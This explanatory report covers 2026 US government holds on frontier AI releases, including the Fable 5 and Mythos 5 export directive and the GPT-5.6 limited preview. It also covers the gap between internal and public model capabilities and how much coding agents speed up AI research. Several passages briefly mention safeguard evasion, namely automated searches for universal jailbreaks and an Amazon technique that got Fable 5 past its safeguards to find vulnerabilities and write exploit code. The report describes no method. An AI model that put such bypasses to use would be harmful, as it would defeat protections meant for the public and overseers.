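# Government limits on releasing frontier AI models and the gap between internal and public capabilities

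## How a model gets from training to the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their staff can use a new model before most customers can. Some models never go on sale. In 2026 the US government began to delay or restrict the release of new frontier models without restricting their training, and people who follow AI policy disagree about the effect. Some expect progress to slow for everyone outside the companies while it continues inside them.

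OpenAI had finished and priced GPT-5.6 when it announced the model on 26 June 2026, but did not put it on general sale. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the US government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. General sale began on 9 July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described GPT-5.6 as the first US frontier model to clear a government access process.

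The request covered only customers, so OpenAI's staff could keep using Sol during the thirteen-day wait. Staff at AI companies use models, among other things, to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents (AI models that write and execute code with little supervision) throughout the day, often several at once, and who now contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI added that AI research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably does not speed up as much as these increases suggest. A hold on sales does not restrict this work. Thirteen days of it may matter little, but a government could hold a model for longer, or hold every model.

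### From the training run to the download

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. That division is too coarse for questions about release, because external deployment can mean giving access to a few partner organisations, to every paying customer, or to anyone who wants to download the model's weights. The stages also overlap, and testing happens during most of them.

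During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Researchers on the project can use intermediate versions of the model, which OpenAI confines to sandboxes (closed computing environments). Outsiders usually know nothing about the model at this point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Outsiders could learn about the model at this stage if the company shared that documentation with them.

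Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development on the grounds that a system in internal deployment is already performing tasks and generating value. Because staff keep using a model after it goes on sale, the definition used here drops "exclusively" and covers any use for real work inside the company that built the model, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

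The models a company's staff use may differ from those customers later buy. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read the company's code or launch training runs. They explain that a product on the market produces user reports, press coverage, independent analysis and scrutiny from competitors, while a model in internal use produces none of these, so outsiders learn about it mainly when the company chooses to disclose information. The law changes this only slightly. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires summaries of the risks of internal use, but the summaries are confidential, omit the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to check them.

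Since late 2026, a few outside groups have had closer access to AI developers' models. Anthropic has given the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors may know a good deal about the best internal models, but the public learns only what they publish.

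Safety testing brings in outside evaluators, specialist attackers whom the company hires to defeat its safeguards, and sometimes governments. OpenAI showed US officials its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 before the June announcement. Allied governments may have to wait for access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which relayed another outlet's report. Occasionally a company tells the public what a model can do before they can use it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model still awaiting release could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

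In a limited release, the company gives the model only to a chosen group of outside organisations. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, so that selected institutions could prepare, and then released Fable 5, a version with built-in safeguards, to the public in June. Widening access in steps like this, with checks in between, is called a staged release. Partners can judge the model for themselves, but everyone else relies largely on the company's figures. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI reported that Sol in its most powerful mode had scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the preview period, noted that SecureBio's biology tests were the only independent results available.

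Public release opens the model to any customer and brings independent benchmarks, complaints and experiments by competitors. The company usually publishes a system card, a long account of its tests, at about the same time. It may still withhold some capabilities from the public. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it would keep reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. Its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and customers whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

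In the last stage, which many models never reach, the developer releases the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, study it and retrain it. OpenAI instead launched GPT-5.6 as a service, through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a programming interface. The difference matters to a government because a company can withdraw a service, but no directive can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic withdrew a service in June 2026, when it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive, days after launching them.

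### The gap and the lag

The internal frontier is the capability of the best model in use inside any laboratory. The public frontier is the capability of the best model that any customer can use. The internal–public gap is the difference between the two on a given date. The release lag is the time from a model's first internal deployment to the public release of a model at least as capable.

Under that definition, the lag ends on the day any company, including a rival, sells a model as good as the laboratory's internal one, even if the laboratory never releases that model.

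One can state the gap in capability or in months. Take an invented scale on which the best internal model gains one point a month, and suppose that equal capability always reaches the public four months after staff first use it. The public frontier then stands where the internal frontier stood four months earlier, and the gap is four points. With steady progress at a rate *r* and a constant lag *L*, the gap *G* is

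*G* = *r* × *L*.

Suppose progress inside the laboratories doubles from one point a month to two, while the lag before public release stays at four months. Once the public frontier also moves at the new rate, the gap between internal and public models is eight points, up from four, though it is still four months. A good deal of confusion about whether outsiders are falling behind comes from mixing these two measures.

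The gap and the lag are harder to measure than the formula suggests. The gap can differ from one capability to another. When a company sells a model but blocks most of its hacking ability, the gap may close for ordinary programming and stay open for cybersecurity. The lag is hard to measure because it begins privately. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, but the date on which OpenAI's staff first worked with it is harder to establish. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, the head of the start-up MagicPath AI, as having tested the model "for months" by then. If so, the release lag was far longer than thirteen days, and the government's hold accounted for only the last part of it.

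### Why models wait without any government

OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening the system against attack. It ran an automated search for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Ten thousand such chips could finish the search in about three days, so it need not delay a release much, but fixing the problems it finds and testing again can take longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks also revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it built better tests.

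Safeguards can also delay a release, because a company can finish measuring a danger well before it can contain it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off a release by six weeks because the company's misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. Johnson reports that Amodei might extend the delay in January.

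Large models are also expensive to serve. Every customer's request occupies chips that the laboratory could use for research, and a model that a few thousand employees can share may be too expensive or too slow for millions of users. OpenAI priced Sol at five times the rate of Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. When it announced a very fast version of Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, it initially limited access to selected customers while it added capacity, though no official had asked it to.

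Secrecy is the hardest cause to observe. Rivals can learn from a public model what is possible, and they can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that a company whose AI can automate AI research gains more from using it than from selling it, because a company that is ahead can use it to get further ahead. They therefore expected companies to reduce external deployment and to keep some systems internal for their whole service life. They based this forecast on incentives and acknowledged how little outsiders know about current internal deployment. A company that keeps a model secret for commercial advantage also has a strong incentive to give a different explanation.

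These causes make it harder to say how much a government hold adds to the lag. If a company would have spent the same weeks testing anyway, the hold adds little or nothing. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI kept testing the model, as did outside attackers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. Some of the thirteen days therefore went into work on the product rather than idle waiting.

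### Two meanings of external progress

People who say that release limits slow "external progress" may be referring to the public frontier, which is the capability of the best public model. They may instead mean the progress of everyone outside the leading laboratories, including academic researchers, start-ups, rival developers and companies that defend computer networks.

A limited release leaves the public frontier unchanged but moves the partners ahead, as it presumably did for Schirano's start-up during its months with GPT-5.6. Conversely, a leading laboratory may push the public frontier up by releasing a much stronger model, while academic researchers learn little about how to build one because they can send it questions but cannot inspect its weights. A hold also hurts some outsiders more than others. A start-up whose product runs on the newest model loses directly, but a rival developer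 with its own chips and data can go on training and may even gain customers while the competing model is unavailable.

OpenAI drew on both meanings when it objected to the June arrangement. It complained that government access processes keep the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Ordinary users go without a better model for a while. Developers and defenders also lose what they would have built or repaired with it, and that loss can continue after release.

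### What a government can restrict

A government that wants to slow or control frontier AI can restrict training, internal use or release. It might forbid training runs above a certain size or allow them only with safety evidence. It might let a run finish and then limit which staff may use the model or what they may do with it. Or it might leave training and internal use unregulated and control only the timing of outside access.

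Companies' own rules can restrict a model's release separately from its internal use or development. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's public release and separately limited employees' use of it. It also plans to try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones, though staff could use the model for other work during that time. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" capability blocked deployment, while the higher "Critical" level also required safeguards during development, regardless of the company's release plans.

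Government limits in 2026 sometimes restricted internal use as well as public release. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June prohibited their use by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). That included foreign nationals employed by Anthropic, and two weeks later some of the company's employees still could not use its most advanced models, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported. The request to OpenAI covered only outside access.

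Kwon and Casper argue that this difference matters because internal deployment is "upstream" of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its best models today shapes which models the public gets later, and when. A limit on training or internal use would therefore slow both frontiers, if it worked. A limit on release affects the public frontier directly and the internal one only indirectly, for instance through lost revenue. The disputes over the 2026 restrictions are mostly about what happens when a government limits only release.

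## What governments have restricted, and for how long

In the summer of 2026 the US government interrupted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The interruptions lasted between 13 and 19 days. President Trump had just signed an executive order to set up a review process for new models, but the process did not exist yet. Officials used export-control law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI.

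### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but Section 3 covers the release of frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a review process.

Officials had to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether a model passes it. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

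Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer could give the government up to 30 days of access to test a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would be the first outside users.

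The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners. Public release comes later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then kept the model with partners for another 13, the public would get it 43 days after the government did. The wait could also be much shorter, since 30 days is a maximum and the developer can continue its own testing in the meantime. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for Congress, describes this sequence correctly and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described government access for up to 30 days "before broader release", which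 can be mistaken for a limit on the public's wait.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured an order without licensing because he wanted to avoid "regulatory capture" by the biggest laboratories. But the clause applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the order neither expanded nor reduced officials' power to block a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a blocking power that it believed it already had.

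### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

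Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems.

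The letter did not mention American customers, but they lost access too. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. A company can block internet addresses in other countries fairly quickly, but the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

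Anthropic disputed how dangerous the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon technique led Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several of these, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers very little they could not already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

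#### Effects on Anthropic's staff

The ban probably affected Anthropic employees on temporary visas and those abroad, but not permanent residents. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations' definition of a foreign national excludes lawful US residents. American employees could keep using both models. The letter did not limit training, although a company presumably does some of its research more slowly when its foreign researchers cannot use its newest models.

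The directive restricted staff by nationality rather than by how they used the models, so it was a poor test of what a deliberate limit on internal use would achieve.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let it tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk of military-intelligence use. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology.

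It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it.

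The Harvard Law Review essay disputes an argument the department could make, that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because they can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Access to a model's weights probably does count as a release of technology, so the directive's legal basis may have been stronger for Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights than for customers.

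Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). If courts accept the department's reading of the law, the department can force a company to withdraw a model within hours, but if they reject it, the government will depend much more on companies' cooperation.

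#### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

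The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general sale on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, so the product is slightly more restrictive than before. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators. Those promises could affect later release dates more than the 19-day interruption did.

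### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before announcing the model on 26 June. On 25 June, news emerged that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked the company to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

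About 20 companies had access at first. OpenAI sent the government names, and officials gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. The request covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as about as good as its existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the hold mainly delayed a price cut for Terra's would-be customers.

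The request had no stated legal basis, and OpenAI presented its compliance as voluntary. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default", but said that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks later". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, ran further tests, and the administration approved the release on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported. General release followed on 9 July, almost exactly when Altman had hoped.

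It is usually hard to know when a company would have released a model without intervention, but in this case Altman gave the date. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes his 26 June post, which said the model was launching that day in limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The full 13 days therefore count as delay. OpenAI kept testing the model during the preview, but by Altman's account it had been ready to sell the model without the extra testing.

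### The delays compared

The table covers delays that the US government is publicly known to have caused. It leaves out delays that companies chose themselves, such as Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos Preview.

| Model | Restriction | Legal basis | Start (2026) | End (2026) | Days of delay | Training or staff use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Licence for access by any foreign national; Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | 12 June | 30 June (controls); 1 July (public access) | 19 without public access | No limit on training; foreign staff lost access |
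| Claude Mythos 5 | Same licence requirement; Anthropic withdrew the model from its partners | Same | 12 June | 26 June (approved organisations); 30 June (controls) | 14 for approved organisations; longer for others | No limit on training; foreign staff lost access until the 26 June exemption |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | About 20 government-approved partners at launch | None stated; a White House request | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | Neither |

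The government restrictions overlapped, so adding up their lengths would exaggerate their effect. They kept at least one of the two companies' newest models off general sale for 27 days, from 12 June to 9 July. For the last eight of those days Fable 5 was back on sale, so anyone could buy a very strong model, although its safeguards blocked a good deal of cybersecurity work.

The Fable 5 case also differs from the GPT-5.6 case because the directive removed a model that customers had already been using for three days. This reduced the capabilities available to the public, whereas the request to OpenAI kept them from increasing.

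### Who chose the customers

By early July, officials were deciding which organisations could use both companies' strongest models. Axios reported that the government and the companies were negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that Altman had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the general release. Meanwhile, the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with the industry, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

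The government kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 after the export controls ended. On 30 June, when a licence was no longer required, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend the model to the wider group of Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. It is therefore hard to give a single date when all previous users regained access.

Critics said the arrangement amounted to licensing. On the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually opposed to the administration, later made much the same case. It argued that Anthropic's experience was a warning to every other developer, and that an administration that picks early users in secret could favour its political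 allies, for example by giving one party's national committee a new model before an election but not the other's.

These critics are right that OpenAI had strong reasons to agree. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause, and a legal order followed after it declined. But this is a single case, and the Amazon report also gave officials a reason to act. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request when officials had no such report, so it is uncertain what would happen to one that did.

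### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Before that day, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies without an invitation had to decide whether to join a framework they could not read.

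Public information about the framework comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release rather than early versions. That would not interfere with training, but the government's review would come near the end of the process, when it is most likely to delay a launch.

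One reported provision could affect internal deployment. During the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. It is unclear whether this refers to the government's employees or the developer's. If it refers to the government's, the rule would only protect the developer's property, and the executive order does require safeguards of that kind against insiders. But if developers had to restrict their own staff's use of a new model for up to a month, the framework would slow internal work as well as release.

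Because the framework excludes open models, it does not cover Chinese laboratories that publish their weights. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two advanced Chinese model families (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). It also seems likely to exclude many American companies with less advanced systems.

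Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for its release, and pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still secret. Conner (2026) confirmed the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, and listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

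#### The autumn releases

GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 all came out in the autumn, after the framework was complete. No company appears to have blamed the framework for delaying any of them. OpenAI's release notes (2026) for a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, announce its general availability on 26 October and don't mention a government review. Anthropic postponed a release in November, but said this was because its own safeguards were unfinished.

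This is only weak evidence that the framework caused no delay. Participating companies may have agreed to keep the details confidential, and a review that outlasted a company's own testing would then lengthen the release lag without outsiders knowing. The summer delays were visible because they were unexpected, but a routine review that companies plan for would be much harder to see, even if it took longer.

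### China's filing duty

China has regulated public access to generative AI since August 2023, under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, regulators have expected companies to do both before launching a chatbot to the general public. The measures set no time limit for the process.

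Under Article 2, a company, university or research institute in China can develop generative AI and use it internally without filing anything under these measures, as long as it does not offer the service to the public in mainland China. The exemption has no upper limit on capability, so it covers even the strongest model in the country.

The Chinese rules are public and binding, whereas the American framework is secret and voluntary. The Chinese rules also focus mainly on what a service might tell its users rather than on its ability to attack computers. Both depend on outside access, so a laboratory in either country can finish a model and have its own staff use it before the duty to file, or the request for a review, applies.

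## The view that public progress slows while internal progress continues

The summer's restrictions delayed customers' access to models but did not restrict training. Several observers took them as a warning that laboratories would keep improving their own models at full speed while everyone else fell behind. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, mostly criticised Washington's changes of course but also argued that restricting models just before release "doesn’t control or slow down the frontier of development". In June the commentator Andrew Curran had predicted that the gap between internal and public models would steadily widen. At about the same time, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post called a wide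 gap dangerous and advised against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

These claims are distinct. Chatham House's point is only about the internal frontier, and it could be right even if the public frontier moved just as fast, a few weeks behind. Curran's prediction is about the gap between the two frontiers, which can grow even while public models improve faster than ever. Whether public progress slows depends on whether the release lag is still getting longer.

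### When a longer lag slows public progress

At any date, the public frontier stands where the internal frontier stood one release lag earlier. If *I*(*t*) is the internal frontier at time *t*, *P*(*t*) the public frontier and *L* the lag, then

*P*(*t*) = *I*(*t* − *L*).

If the internal frontier rises at a steady rate *r*, it follows that

public growth = *r* × (1 − d*L*/d*t*).

The term d*L*/d*t* is how fast the lag changes, for instance half a month of extra lag per month. When the lag is constant, this term is zero and both frontiers grow at the rate *r*, however long the lag is.

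A fixed review period delays public progress without slowing it. Suppose a government holds every new model for 30 days. Each model reaches customers 30 days late, so the time between releases is the same as it would have been without the review. Customers stay 30 days behind where they would have been, but they do not fall further behind.

Public progress slows only while the lag between internal and public models is growing. Suppose the best internal models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is close to the recent trend. The ECI, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. If the lag rises steadily from two months to five over a six-month period, each month adds half a month of lag, so public growth falls by half, to 7 points a year. The public frontier then gains 3.5 points over those six months instead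 of 7. Once the lag stops rising, public growth returns to 14 points a year, but public models remain 3.5 points below where they would otherwise have been.

| Case | Internal growth (ECI points a year) | Release lag | Public growth (ECI points a year) | Gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, steady lag | 14 | 2 months | 14 | 2.3 |
| Lag lengthening over six months | 14 | 2 months, rising to 5 | 7 | 2.3, rising to 5.8 |
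| Longer, steady lag | 14 | 5 months | 14 | 5.8 |
| Internal progress doubles, lag unchanged | 28 | 5 months | 14 for five months, then 28 | 5.8, rising to 11.7 |

In the last row, the gap in points doubles although the lag stays the same. Public progress also doubles five months later. A widening gap in points is therefore poor evidence that release limits have slowed public progress.

By the same arithmetic, the holds of summer 2026 had small effects. At 14 points a year, the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 amounted to about half a point and the 19-day interruption of Fable 5 to about 0.7 points. These figures assume that no other company was selling an equally good model; if one was, the effects were smaller. The effects were also temporary unless officials hold later models for as long. When the lag shrinks back to its old length, d*L*/d*t* is negative and the public frontier briefly grows faster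 than the internal one.

Public growth would halve permanently only if the lag lengthened by six months every year. A lag of five months would become 17 months after two years. Routine paperwork would not make the lag keep growing like this. The AI Futures author worries about several laws that attach duties to release, including California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a transparency report, including an assessment of catastrophic risk, before they release a frontier model. Such a duty may add some weeks to the lag, but roughly the same number for each release.

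Rules that become more burdensome as models become more capable are a more plausible cause of a lasting slowdown. A government might add a new dangerous capability to its tests every year, or refuse to approve a model until developers build safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. The post also mentions proposals to make developers liable for substantial harm. These could delay public release without affecting internal use, which does not harm outsiders directly. If the potential damages grew with each generation of models, companies might wait longer to release each one.

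The formula describes an average over several releases, because real models arrive in jumps. It also leaves out any effect of the lag on internal growth. Lost sales might slow the laboratories, and rivals might progress more slowly while they can't distil a new model.

### Whether internal models speed up research

During a hold on release, staff can still use the model, but this affects the gap only if it helps them build the next one. If it helps a lot, internal capabilities grow faster and each month of lag adds more points to the gap.

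Growth rates have changed before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. This shows that the growth rate can nearly double, but because the acceleration coincided with a change in training methods, it does not show that AI research assistants can cause a similar increase.

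#### What the laboratories report

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed during the period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

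The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These weaknesses matter because, as OpenAI warned in September, failure at any step from designing an improvement to including it in a training run can hold up the whole process. The rise in experiments per researcher also came with far more computing power, so it can't all be attributed to the agents.

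OpenAI's staff evidently value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the trade was hypothetical. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

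Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. This is a direct case of an internal tool improving the next model, though the interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

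In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. The company also found that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the chips and made up about 85% of the decrease. If a government stopped a company from selling a model, the chips that would have served customers would probably be used for research too. A release limit might then speed up internal work slightly, at least until the lost income began to matter.

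Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If people still do the slowest quarter of a project, handing over the rest may shorten it only a little.

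#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

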